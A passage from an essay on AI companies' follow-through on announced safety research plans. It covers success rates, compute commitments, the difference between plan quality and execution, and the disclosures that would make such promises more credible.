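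Changing course is part of good research, and "replaced" is not a criticism of a company that had good evidence for the change. Replaced plans still count as non-successes because the rates are meant to estimate how likely a plan is to happen as announced, and someone relying on that particular work needs to know that it may not. Counting the one "replaced" research bet, Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, as a success would raise the rate from 68% to 74%.

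Companies can also make promises that let them change methods as they learn. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing to a share for safety before anyone knew which safety technology would work had little downside, unless the safety work also made models more capable. Gan's model is simplified, and the exception matters because much alignment research does improve products. Still, the result suggests that a company unsure of its methods could commit the resources and leave the methods open. OpenAI's 2023 announcement took this approach, but it isn't a good example because OpenAI didn't say how it would measure the compute.

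A developer may carry out a poor plan, so the plan's chance of success needs a separate estimate. A company might be 90% likely to carry out a plan that has a 5% chance of working, which gives it a 4.5% chance of success. A plan with a 40% chance of being carried out and a 30% chance of working if it is would have a 12% chance of success. A reader who cares about safety should prefer the second plan, even though its developer will more often seem to have broken its word. A developer's record of follow-through is mainly useful for deciding how much to believe its next announcement.

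### What would earn a smaller discount

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that a commitment specify both its goal and what evidence would be enough to show completion. Its researchers think companies could probably disclose more at no cost to their finances, reputation or security. A frontier developer could publish:

- the unit, the starting quantity and a yearly schedule for any promise of compute, staff or money
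- chip-hours and staff for each major research question, counted the same way every year
- the name of the person responsible for each project, and of a successor when that person leaves
- a probability for each goal, with the company's record on similar goals beside it
- a short notice when a project ends, with the reason and any work that replaces it
- the name of an outside judge who can see the private evidence and publish a disagreement

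The second item is probably feasible. In its September post, OpenAI reported how its chip use changed after it restricted work on Astra in August. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, while the share going to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A company that can track its chips this closely by type of model could probably also work out how many of them its alignment researchers use.
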